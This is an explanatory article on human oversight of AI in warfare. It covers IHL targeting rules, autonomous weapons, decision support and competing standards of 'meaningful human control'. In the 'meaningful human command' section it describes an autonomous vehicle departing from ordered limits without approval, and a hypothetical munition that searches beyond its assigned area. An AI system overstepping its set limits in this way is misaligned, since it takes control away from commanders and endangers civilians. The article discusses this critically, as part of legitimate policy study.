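# Human oversight of AI in armed conflict: what the law can require and whether AI can do the overseeing

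## How the law of war governs an attack, and where AI enters

Human oversight of AI in armed conflict is how people direct, check, stop or review the AI systems that militaries use to find, choose and strike targets. These systems range from software that sorts drone footage to munitions that select and attack a radar station without a further order. Most states say that humans must stay in charge, though they disagree about what that requires. Some people want human control because they expect it to make attacks more lawful, with fewer wrong buildings hit and fewer civilians killed. Others hold that a person must make any decision to kill, whatever the result. A machine that checked attacks better than a person does could in principle replace the person under the first view, but not under the second.

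International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, governs how a war is fought, regardless of who started it or why. Its main rules on attacks date from 1977, decades before any army used machine learning to look for targets.

### Distinction, proportionality, precautions

The rules are in Additional Protocol I, a treaty that supplements the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a Geneva organisation that promotes IHL, publishes the text as the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*. Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in ...". Shooting down an incoming aircraft is therefore an attack in the legal sense, just as bombing is.

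Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which requires the parties to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". The status of a bridge, for example, can therefore change within days. Civilians lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting, and soldiers gain protection when they surrender or when wounds put them out of action. In case of doubt, the Protocol presumes that a person is a civilian and that a house, school or place of worship is serving its ordinary purpose. Image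 software recognises shapes well, but that is only part of the task of distinction. Article 51 also bans indiscriminate attacks, including those with any weapon that its user cannot direct at a specific military objective.

The proportionality rule, also in Article 51, prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian loss would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Both the loss and the advantage are forecasts, so the legality of an attack under this rule depends on what the attacker could expect, not on the outcome. The treaty does not specify how much civilian loss a given military advantage can justify. States have also disagreed about what to count in the comparison. In a 1991 declaration, reproduced in the Dutch Treaty Database, Australia counted the advantage of the attack as a whole, including the security of the attacking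 forces.

Article 57, on precautions, is the rule that matters most for human oversight because it names the people who must act. It sets a general duty of constant care to spare civilians, then places three obligations on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and refrain from launching an attack that would break the rule of proportionality. Attackers must also give civilians effective advance warning unless circumstances do not permit it, and where several objectives would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

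Under the article, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive, but the drafters did not specify who must cancel or suspend it. A speaker at the Sanremo round table of the International Institute of Humanitarian Law (IIHL 2021) gave the usual answer, that the duty to take precautions continues up to the strike and sometimes through it, and falls on whoever has the authority and the practical ability to take them. Some states have declared that certain precautions apply only from a given level of command upward. The speaker also said that precautions come before the proportionality assessment, because nobody can estimate the civilian harm properly until the planners have decided how to attack.

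How much an attacker must do to check a target depends on what is "feasible". Under Algeria's declaration, feasibility depends on the circumstances and on "the information and means available at the time", while under Austria's the information the commander actually had is decisive. A target recommendation from software becomes part of the information a commander may rely on, even if it later proves wrong. But software also adds to the means available, so an army that owns a tool for spotting civilians near a target may find it harder to argue that checking was not feasible.

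### Whom the rules bind

A treaty binds the states that join it. The ICRC (2024) counted 174 parties to Additional Protocol I in June 2024, and Andorra has joined since. China, Russia, Ukraine, France, the United Kingdom and North Korea are parties. The Dutch Treaty Database lists the United States, Iran and Pakistan as having signed in 1977 but never ratified, and it does not list Israel, India or Türkiye. Several of the states with the most advanced military AI are therefore outside the treaty. A party owes its duties under the Protocol only to other parties and to opponents who accept and apply it.

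Customary law fills most of the gap. It consists of rules that states follow in practice and accept as legally binding, and it applies even to states that never joined the corresponding treaty. The ICRC's study, *Customary International Humanitarian Law* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck), sets out distinction between civilians and military targets in Rules 1 to 10, proportionality in Rule 14 and precautions in Rules 15 to 21. According to the ICRC's online casebook, the customary rules on the conduct of hostilities also apply in civil wars, whereas Protocol I was written for wars between states. In a war between the United States and Iran, the rules described above would bind both sides as custom.

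Which rules a non-party accepts as custom can be hard to establish. Cadwalader (2011), in *The Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities in Additional Protocol I*, found no single authoritative list of the provisions that the United States regards as binding and pieced one together from manuals, directives and official statements. The American position on the points relevant here has since become clearer. In the third update of its Law of War Manual, the US Department of Defense describes a legal duty to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives, and adds a section on feasible steps for verifying a target.

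### Duties that begin before the attack

Article 36 requires states to review new weapons long before anyone picks a target. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". This wording is broad enough to cover software that changes how an army attacks, even if the software fires nothing. But the article prescribes no procedure, and each state reviews its own weapons without any outside check or duty to publish its findings. The treaty binds only the states that are party to it, and lawyers dispute whether customary law contains the same obligation.

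A legal review of a weapon assumes that the weapon tested is the one later used. That assumption fails when the software keeps learning in the field. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that a system able to change its own program during use almost certainly could not be tested and verified as the law requires before fielding. Ordinary software updates raise a milder form of the problem, because someone must decide when an updated system counts as new.

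Article 82 requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level" on applying the Conventions and the Protocol and on teaching them to the troops. It does not require a lawyer to approve each strike or a commander to follow the advice.

### One strike, step by step

Armed forces name the phases of targeting differently, but most versions include the same six steps: find the target, identify it, assess the likely civilian harm, approve the strike, carry it out, and assess the result. An invented case shows where AI can act in each step. An army wants to stop the shelling of a town and suspects that the enemy keeps the shells somewhere along a stretch of country road.

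At the *find* stage, drones film the road for days, producing far more video than analysts can watch. Recognition software marks the lorries, counts their trips, matches them with intercepted radio traffic and puts one warehouse on a list of places to examine more closely. Such lists are unreliable when targets are rare. Suppose 5,000 civilian lorries and 20 military ones use the road, and the software wrongly flags one civilian lorry in a hundred. It will raise 50 false alarms and at most 20 correct ones. A false alarm at this stage breaks no rule and hurts nobody, provided that people later in the chain treat it as a lead to check.

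At the identification stage, the duty to verify requires planners to establish whether the warehouse serves the enemy's military action today. AI can compare new images with old ones, translate intercepted calls and attach a confidence score to its conclusion. But a score of 90 per cent for "military lorry" does not show whether the shells are still inside, or whether villagers have moved in for shelter. If the building normally stores grain and doubt remains, the law presumes that it still does.

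*Assess the civilian harm.* Software can model the blast, combine it with data on who lives nearby, and predict casualties for different bombs, angles and hours of the day. AI could most directly serve the duty to minimise harm at this step, for example by showing that a smaller bomb at three in the morning would spare the neighbouring house. The forecast depends on the previous step being right. If an analyst or a program has wrongly classed the people inside as fighters, they are not counted as civilians, and the strike can appear proportionate when it is not. Somebody must then judge whether the remaining expected deaths are excessive, which a blast model cannot do.

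A commander decides whether to *approve* the attack, often with a legal adviser at hand. AI can rank the warehouse against other targets, recommend a weapon and draft the file the commander relies on. Its influence is easy to miss because the commander sees the case in the form and order the software presents it.

During the strike, guidance software steers the munition and may correct its aim by matching the camera image to a stored picture. If a bus stops outside the warehouse after launch, a drone crew watching live video can divert the munition, and the duty to cancel requires them to do so. If jamming has cut the radio link, only the munition's own software can change its course, and a munition that cannot detect the bus will continue toward the warehouse.

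*Assess the result.* Software estimates the damage by comparing images from before and after the attack. It may recommend a second strike, which is a new attack, so every legal duty applies again. If the assessment records only that a building was destroyed, and not who was inside, the army won't learn of an error in identification, which can then recur in later attacks.

### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

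Two kinds of system appear in this sequence. A decision-support system proposes or ranks targets, or advises on an attack, and leaves the decision to a person; in the example, it is used in every step except the strike. An autonomous weapon chooses the target during the strike itself. The US Department of Defense's definition, which Lundgren and Wood take as typical, covers any weapon that, once switched on, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The same recognition software can be used in both kinds of system, but only with decision support does a person decide whether to act on its output.

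That definition doesn't mention AI. Lundgren and Wood point out that it covers purely mechanical devices, even landmines, as well as anti-radiation missiles and missile interceptors that armies have had for decades. Autonomy in weapons is therefore not new, but AI widens the range of targets a weapon can select for itself and the range of places where a commander might want it to do so.

Writers often describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and firing. With a human *in* the loop, the weapon attacks only what a person has chosen. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper drone, for example, watch the target on video and release the missile themselves. With a human *on* the loop, the weapon selects targets and fires by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The Patriot air-defence system works this way in its automatic mode, and the American definition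 of autonomous weapons expressly includes such supervised weapons. With a human *out of* the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. The standard example is Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal and then dives on the source.

The terms are useful but rough, because they describe the last moments before impact and leave out everything people decided earlier. Whoever launches a Harpy has still planned and decided on an attack, choosing the area, the time and the type of target, though perhaps without knowing which radar it will hit or who will be standing beside it. The terms can overstate the human role in decision support, which keeps a person in the loop by definition, whether that person studied the recommendation for an hour or clicked through it in seconds.

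### The forum in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a treaty with more than 120 parties that bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for over a decade, and a Group of Governmental Experts drafts possible rules. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a text.

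Definitions matter politically in such a forum because a state can escape a rule by describing its weapons differently. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and on that basis announced that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them. Lundgren and Wood think the ministry wrote the definition to fit the announcement. The ministry has since softened the definition.

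In 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts agreed on a definition close to the American one, but added that the system must be capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood object that this is still far too broad, because an interceptor built only to destroy missiles can kill people when debris falls on a town. They are right about the wording, but how much the breadth matters depends on the rules attached to the definition. Including air defence does no harm if those rules permit it.

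## What "meaningful human control" means

A definition of autonomous weapons determines which weapons a rule covers, but not what people must do when they use one. Campaigners and many governments say people must have "meaningful human control," which means real and informed control over the use of force. People disagree about what counts as real and informed, and three cases show how their views differ.

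- A warship carries an automatic gun that detects incoming missiles and shoots them down. The crew switch it on and can switch it off, but they do not approve each shot.
- A commander launches a munition that searches an area for up to six hours and dives on any enemy radar it detects. Nobody can call it back.
- Software compiles a list of targets. An analyst approves the entries one by one, and aircraft then strike them.

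The gun and the munition are autonomous weapons. The target list is decision support, so a person formally makes every decision.

### Control over each attack

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. Its paper *Killer Robots* (2013) responded to British policy. A minister had promised the House of Lords that weapons would "always be under human control", yet a 2011 Defence Ministry doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" from an aircraft that reports targets to one that fires on its own sensors. According to the note, such an attack would be entirely legal if the system had assessed the legal principles properly. In a Commons debate of June 2013, which Parallel Parliament reproduces as *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), another minister added that a person always sets the parameters of automatic defensive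 weapons. Article 36 had already explained that this was not enough, because somebody sets some parameters for every conceivable weapon, so a promise of "human control" in that sense would not rule out any of them.

The group therefore listed three requirements, which it did not claim were complete:

- *Information.* The operator and the planners need adequate knowledge of the target area, the reason why any specific object came up as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that place.
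- *Action.* A person must take a positive step to start the attack.
- *Accountability.* Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for its outcome.

All this applies to "individual attacks". Other people soon dropped those two words, as the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) noted in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*. It then became unclear whether they wanted control over a weapon system, its critical functions or each attack.

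Much depends on what counts as one attack. Article 36 accepts that a single attack may include several objects, so a crew that switches on the gun against an expected salvo has arguably started one attack and understood it, but a crew that leaves it on for weeks in a busy strait has not. The radar munition is harder to defend as meaningful control because, although launching it is a positive step, the commander cannot know what will be standing beside a radar in the fifth hour. The analyst also takes a positive step with every approval, though perhaps without the necessary information. In a later briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must mean more than pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt.

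The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that includes staff of Article 36, proposed a stricter version in 2014. This version required "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate on the target, and a means of quickly stopping the attack. Neither the gun nor the munition meets this standard, since missiles leave the gun's operator no time to deliberate and nobody can stop the munition.

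### Starting from weapons already in use

Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, objected that ICRAC had described control that has hardly ever existed in war. Since at least the catapult, commanders have used weapons without live knowledge of the target area and without being able to stop a projectile after launch. Most weapons in history would fail ICRAC's definition, so it cannot show what autonomy changes.

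Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, started from how soldiers use weapons today. A fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies wholly on sensors and computers, and another computer then steers the missile. They regard the pilot as in control. They contrast this with someone who sits in a room and presses a button whenever a light bulb comes on. If each press fires a weapon, a human has fired it without knowing what the target is.

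They derived three conditions from such comparisons. The first is that operators make "informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons". The second is that operators have enough information to ensure that their actions are lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context. The third is that proper design, testing and training ensure effective control over the weapon's use. Nobody needs complete information. A pilot may rely on a colleague's choice of target, in which case the colleague is accountable for that choice and the pilot for releasing the weapon.

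The ship's gun is clearly under meaningful human control. Horowitz and Scharre count at least 30 countries with supervised defences of this kind, whose crews set the rules of engagement, decide when to activate the system and turn it off when conditions change. *Autonomous Weapon Systems at the United Nations* (Horowitz, Scharre and Sayler, 2014) explains that the automatic modes exist because several missiles arriving at once could overwhelm a ship. The analyst exercises meaningful control only if they weigh evidence about each target. Otherwise, they are like the person watching the light bulb.

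The munition is a harder case. Under this definition, operators need not be able to recall it, provided they understand how it behaves. But the commander's information must remain accurate for six hours, and a mobile radar could park beside a clinic in that time. Sari (2026) divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, classifying the target legally and singling out the particular object. Because the duty concerns the object actually attacked, Sari concludes that nobody can fully meet it when activating the weapon. If Sari is right, the commander never knows quite enough at launch, and the machine must do part of the verifying.

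Horowitz and Scharre define sufficient information as what people need to carry out an attack lawfully. This makes their definition practical for armed forces, but it adds little to what the law of war already requires.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from moral responsibility instead. They borrow John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. A potent drug can stop the process from responding to reasons, and brainwashing can replace it with one that isn't the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which soldiers act, and adapt both requirements accordingly.

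Their *tracking* condition is that the system must be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software and hardware lie between a person and the final effect. They explain responsiveness with Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that a soldier uses some method to check for children at a target. The method tracks the facts if two statements hold:

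1. If there were no children, the method would not report any.
2. If there were children, it would report them.

A weapon's method must give the correct answer in the actual case, and it must be one that would also have done so if the facts had been different. The philosophers cite an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. A weapon must also track reasons as well as facts, so that its behaviour changes when the people behind it would have reason to change their minds.

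The *tracing* condition requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system be able to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. This person need not be present at the attack, because responsibility can come from an earlier decision. Drunk drivers, for example, are responsible for crashes they can no longer prevent, because they chose to drink before driving.

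On the open sea, a fast object closing on a warship is almost always a missile, so even a simple sensor can track what matters to the crew. In more crowded skies, a simple sensor may fail to do so. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed the pilots. The radar munition responds to a signal but not to a family sheltering beside the antenna, so it fails the tracking condition unless planners use it only where no civilians could be. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow planners to meet the condition by restricting where a system operates. For self-driving cars, they suggest separate lanes, which remove the situations a car cannot handle.

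They accept an odd consequence of their account. A commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the law, and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway, has meaningful human control over it, because the weapon serves the commander's bad reasons and the commander is clearly guilty. A conscientious commander who overrates the same weapon may lack that control. Their definition sets a condition for responsibility and does not guarantee that an attack is lawful.

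In the analyst's case, the tracing condition is the harder one to meet. The programmers may know the software's limits but assume that the military will make the moral decisions. The analyst may accept responsibility but trust the software too much. In that case, no single person both understands the software's limits and feels answerable for the decisions, so tracing fails even though a human approved every target.

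### Control spread across an organisation

Merel Ekelhof thinks the debate has looked for control in the wrong person. In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), Ekelhof argued that any analysis of human control should begin with how armed forces actually choose and attack targets. *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, works through one targeting mission. The post draws on conversations with more than 50 practitioners and does not state the ICRC's own position.

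An F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night with heavy rain. The pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of civilian harm, a choice of bombs, the aim points and a weather forecast. After flying to within range, the pilot presses the release when the aircraft's computer indicates the best moment, and the bomb steers itself by satellite. The pilot never sees the target, gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander did that work before take-off.

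A test that looks only at the pilot might therefore find no meaningful control in a routine strike by a crewed aircraft. Ekelhof proposes asking instead how the military organisation as a whole controls its critical targeting decisions. Control is spread across many people, and sometimes technology, and there may be no single moment that counts as the decision. Ekelhof developed this argument in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), which concludes that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

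On this account, the people who set the gun's operating limits share control of it, and the staff who studied the munition's search area share control of the munition. But Ekelhof offers a way of looking at control and doesn't say how much is enough, so the account alone can't settle whether either weapon is under meaningful human control. The approach also needs care in cases like the analyst's. The F-16 pilot could rely on the target file because other people had examined the compound. If the analyst relies in the same way on a list compiled by software, nobody has examined what is on it, even though the organisation chart looks the same.

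### By design, in planning and during the attack

People can exercise control during design, planning and the attack itself. In design, engineers, testers and trainers make a weapon predictable and teach others its limits. In planning, commanders and their staff decide whether to use it and restrict the targets, area and hours. During the attack, operators have control if they can watch, redirect or stop the weapon. The ship's gun is subject to all three kinds of control, though control during the attack is weak. The munition is controlled only through design and planning. The analyst takes part in planning, and another person may or may not be watching when the bomb falls.

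Campaigners and governments disagree about whether the early kinds of control can replace the late one. *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records an exchange on this among members of the Geneva expert group and observers. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before the weapon selects a target, and Australia, Brazil and France agreed that the law does not always require direct control. Human Rights Watch answered that control belongs at the time of the attack, because the balance between civilian harm and military advantage can change quickly. It added that a stop button's usefulness depends on how much time the operator has to press it.

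Each kind of control deals with different errors. An operator watching a screen cannot fix a sensor that confuses airliners with missiles, and a good sensor does not correct a planner who chose the wrong town. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* describes an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants, and criticises asking only about the operator when the developers and the campaign planner also made choices. One kind of control can still partly make up for another. If the commander cuts the munition's search from six hours to twenty minutes, fewer people can wander into the area, so being unable to recall it matters less.

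### Judgement, control and command

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Article 36 once listed "appropriate" and "human judgement" among the alternative wordings for its own idea, but governments now distinguish between judgement and control. In the 2025 consultation, Australia and Britain described judgement as the decision whether, where and how to use a weapon, and control as the means of limiting its effects. A commander can exercise good judgement in launching a munition that nobody can influence afterwards, which the American wording permits but a rule requiring control during the attack forbids.

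The recent Geneva drafts use a compromise phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It lets the amount and timing of control vary with the weapon, the surroundings and the mission, so limits set in advance can be enough. But it requires control as well as judgement, and would rule out a munition that can roam without limits of place or time, even if the decision to launch it was sound. Austria and Belgium would have preferred "meaningful". Human Rights Watch thinks the control available should determine where an army may use a weapon, and that the phrase reverses this by letting the place determine how much control the weapon needs.

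"Meaningful human command" would allow machines the most freedom. Devitt introduced the term in 2023, and Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues redefined it in *Meaningful Human Command* (2026). Their definition is based on mission command, the military practice in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates choose the method. Hepworth and colleagues want machines to receive orders in the same way, and even to delegate parts of a task to other machines.

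Their example is a driverless vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to report any detour that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7 per cent detour, and the vehicle's message does not get through. It takes the detour anyway because the aim is to save the soldier, and the commander approves afterwards. This is sensible for an ambulance, but a munition with the same freedom might search beyond its assigned area because the commander's aim was to silence the enemy's radars. Context-appropriate control would forbid that, because humans control such a weapon through its fixed limits.

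Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight with the power to intervene. Neither Horowitz and Scharre nor the Delft philosophers require this, so the definition makes the proposal by Hepworth and colleagues look more necessary than it is. Mission command also depends on mutual trust between commander and subordinate, and Hepworth and colleagues concede that this principle does not apply to machines.

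The table applies each standard to the three cases. Most of the answers are inferences, because few of these writers discussed the exact situations.

| Standard | Ship's gun | Six-hour radar search | Analyst with a machine-made list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 | Yes, against a known threat for a limited time | No, unless planners know what will be near every radar | Only if the analyst knows why each target is listed |
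| ICRAC | No | No | Only with time to deliberate, a current view of the target and a way to stop the strike |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Yes | Only if the information at launch stays good for six hours | Only if the analyst weighs the evidence |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Yes, where the sensor can tell missiles from other aircraft | Only where nothing near a radar would change the commander's mind | No, if nobody both understands the software and feels answerable |
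| Ekelhof | Depends on who set its limits | Depends on how staff studied the area | Depends on who else examined the targets |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Yes | Yes, after a sound decision to launch | Yes, if the approval involves real judgement |
| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Yes | Yes, within suitable limits of target, place and time | Outside the draft, which covers only autonomous weapons |
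| Meaningful human command | Yes | Yes, perhaps with freedom to depart from the limits | Yes, and approval of each entry may be unnecessary |

### Too vague to be law?

Critics doubt that the phrase can serve as a legal rule because it has so many readings. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition it could become "an empty platitude". In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook supports the standard but calls it "useless, and potentially harmful" until someone says what it means in practice, and proposes a three-factor test. In the 2025 consultation, the United States objected to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" because states interpret all such terms differently. It preferred to spell out the existing legal duties and the measures that help soldiers meet them. Russia called the term subjective.

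Supporters can reply that the law of war already depends on vague words. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to do everything "feasible" to verify a target and to take "reasonable" precautions at sea and in the air. Neither word has a numerical threshold. Commanders apply them, lawyers and governments argue over the results, and a shared understanding slowly forms. Drafters can also add detail. The group Article 36 told the consultation that "meaningful human control" is shorthand that must be spelled out in specific obligations. South Korea suggested an explanatory footnote, and Austria suggested an annex of good practice.

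Scoring human control numerically does not remove the difficulty of defining it. In *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score human control from 0 to 1. They give a weight of 0.30 to the ability to override a system, 0.25 each to understanding and predicting it, and 0.10 each to the time available and to later audit. They acknowledge that the weights are illustrative. Anyone who thinks understanding matters more than overriding can choose other weights and get different scores.

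The comparison with "feasible" and "reasonable" answers only part of the objection. Those words leave open how much an attacker must do, but the purpose is clearly to hit military targets and spare civilians. "Meaningful" leaves open both how much control is required and what the control is for, and people want human control for different reasons.

### Better outcomes, or a person's decision

To illustrate the difference, Horowitz and Scharre imagine a weapon that meets every requirement of the law of war and ask whether anything would still be wrong with using it without human control.

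Those who value control for its results would say no. Similarly, Australia said in the 2025 consultation that control is a means of complying with the law and not a separate legal requirement. On this view, how much control to demand depends on the evidence. If a ship's gun reacts better than any sailor can, requiring a sailor to approve each shot would only get sailors killed.

Others would still object. Article 36 argues that no formula shows when civilian harm becomes excessive, so the proportionality rule calls for a moral judgement. It adds that obeying the law has value because people could choose to break it, and nobody would want a machine with that freedom. On this view, even if a machine reached the same result as a conscientious commander, no person would have made the judgement the law requires. The Holy See goes further and considers it wrong in itself to let any machine control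 life and death, however advanced.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini combine the two reasons. They want humans to act as a safeguard when the machine fails, to bear accountability, and to exercise moral agency. The safeguard is meant to improve outcomes, while moral agency requires a person whatever the outcome. Accountability can support either reason. The prospect of punishment may make commanders more careful, but one can also argue that victims are owed a human who answers for what happened, even if punishment deters nobody.

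The two camps hardly disagree about the ship's gun, since its targets are missiles. They disagree about the radar munition because it may kill a crew that no person singled out. Yet artillery has long killed soldiers the gunners never saw. Anyone who insists on a human decision must explain why choosing a grid square for a shell counts as one and choosing a search area for a munition does not. Differences in time and uncertainty are plausible answers, but both are matters of degree.

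Both views have uncomfortable implications in the analyst's case. If careful trials showed that the analyst's interventions made the target list worse, someone concerned only with outcomes would have to remove the analyst, while someone who insists on a human decision would keep the analyst, demand real deliberation instead of a click, and accept that more civilians might die.

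## Whether existing law already requires a human decision

Governments would have less freedom to choose between better outcomes and a person's decision if the law of war already required a human to decide. The treaties on the conduct of attacks do not say this directly, but some lawyers and campaigners think the existing rules imply it. If they are right, the duty already covers states that would never join a new treaty. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

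1. IHL binds states and people, not machines.
2. The rules on proportionality and precautions call for an evaluation in the circumstances of each attack.
3. Nobody may delegate that evaluation to a machine or complete it far in advance.
4. A person must therefore make the evaluation for each attack.

The effect of this duty depends on what "attack" means. If it means an operation, such as launching the six-hour radar munition, the duty is easy to meet, because somebody always decides to launch. If it means each strike, the duty would outlaw nearly every autonomous weapon, including the ship's gun.

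### The law binds people

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defends most of this reasoning. It points out that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so IHL works only through what people decide and do. Article 57 accordingly places its main duties on those who plan or decide upon an attack. Lewis's *On ‘Responsible AI’ in War* (2022) also argues that international law presupposes human agents. It infers that armed forces may use an AI tool in war only if people can administer, understand and assess its use and attribute that use to somebody. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law notes that the American Law of War Manual also places the duties of distinction and proportionality on persons, not weapons.

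Critics of the argument accept all this, and some build on it. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, holds that autonomous weapons do not decide anything. A weapon might fire when its camera image matches a stored picture with a probability above 95 per cent, and otherwise keep searching. The people who chose that rule and switched the weapon on have decided to kill whatever fits it. The ICRC agrees that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack.

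This shows that a human must be responsible for what the weapon does, but not that a human must decide on each strike. If the law requires a building's owner to keep its lifts safe, the owner can still rely on an emergency brake, but is responsible for installing a bad one. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, treats weapons in much the same way. An operator who picks no target still commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack by sending a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants into an area where the two mix, although proving the crime in court is a separate problem.

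The premise does rule out a system that could start attacks nobody had planned or decided upon, because nobody would then have carried out the duties in Article 57. But a commander who launches the six-hour munition has plainly decided upon an attack.

### What the rules ask people to judge

Proportionality offers the best support for the claim that each attack needs its own evaluation. Schmitt, though a critic of the wider argument, gives an example that supports it. Destroying a command post brings more military advantage early in a war than when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. An attack on the post that is expected to kill five civilians may therefore be lawful in the first case and unlawful in the second.

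Peter Asaro, a philosopher and co-founder of ICRAC, goes further in a passage that Heller quotes. Asaro writes that the moral judgement itself partly sets the values being compared. If that is right, there are no fixed values for a machine to look up. A commander who decides that a bridge is worth endangering two families, for example, settles the bridge's value in making that decision.

Distinction is more contested. The ICRC says that the definitions of "combatant" and "military objective" require value judgements that nobody can fully reduce to a formula. Sassòli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, calls it a misconception that IHL requires a value judgement about a person before anyone may kill them. He argues that whether someone may be targeted depends on their status as a combatant or civilian and on their visible behaviour. A soldier in uniform is a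 lawful target even when asleep far from the front. Heller extends the point to surrender, arguing that soldiers gain protection when they clearly express an intention to surrender, for instance by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, and that software can learn to recognise such signals.

The two sides disagree about a scenario in *Losing Humanity* (2012), the Human Rights Watch report that Schmitt was answering. A frightened mother runs after her two children, shouting at them to stop playing with toy guns near a soldier. Human Rights Watch thought that a soldier would recognise the fear and the game, but that a robot might see two armed people and a third running towards it. Sassòli replied that nobody's state of mind matters here, because even if the children wanted to kill the soldier, he could not lawfully fire if the guns were visibly toys. Heller adds that telling toy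 guns from real ones is a task for image recognition, but concedes that a human would understand the scene better if the toys looked entirely real and the mother shouted nothing to show that the children were playing.

The ICRC considers such signals less uniform than the critics suppose. Canada and the United States take a white flag as a wish to negotiate, while Belgium and France take it as surrender. Wounded soldiers may lie still, gesture incoherently or move towards the enemy to get help. The ICRC also gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The thief remains protected if the motive is personal gain, but loses protection if the theft is meant to help the enemy. This example fits poorly with the ICRC's own 2009 guidance, cited by Heller, under which the objective purpose of an act matters instead of the person's mindset. Still, the two thefts could look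 identical on camera, so somebody would have to find out where the weapons were going.

How much judgement an attack requires varies greatly. Shooting down an incoming missile requires hardly any, while attacking a man in civilian clothes who is carrying a crate may require a great deal. Schmitt describes a tank formation in a remote desert, which even a weapon unable to recognise civilians could lawfully attack because there are none to harm. Before such an attack, someone must still have established that no civilians are present.

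### Whether a machine may apply a commander's judgement

The requirement to evaluate an attack does not show who must do the evaluating. In the ICRC's view, machines may carry out technical tasks, but people must determine whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's processes are good enough for it. Human Rights Watch argued in 2012 that nobody could program a robot to duplicate the psychological processes that a proportionality judgement requires.

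Schmitt agreed that machines were unlikely to assess military advantage well in the near future, but thought that they might not have to. His alternative works like this:

- Before the mission, people decide how much expected civilian harm the destruction of one enemy tank could justify. They set this limit low, because the value of a tank varies.
- They program the limit into the weapon and change it as the war develops.
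- When the weapon finds a tank, its software estimates the harm that a strike would cause nearby.
- The weapon attacks only if the estimate is below the limit. Rules written in advance may adjust the limit, for example by raising it when the weapon finds a concentration of tanks.

Armed forces already divide the work in a similar way. American forces use the "collateral damage estimate methodology" to predict casualties, and the higher the prediction, the more senior the officer who judges whether the harm would be excessive. Under Schmitt's scheme, people would still make that judgement, but they would make it in advance for a type of case.

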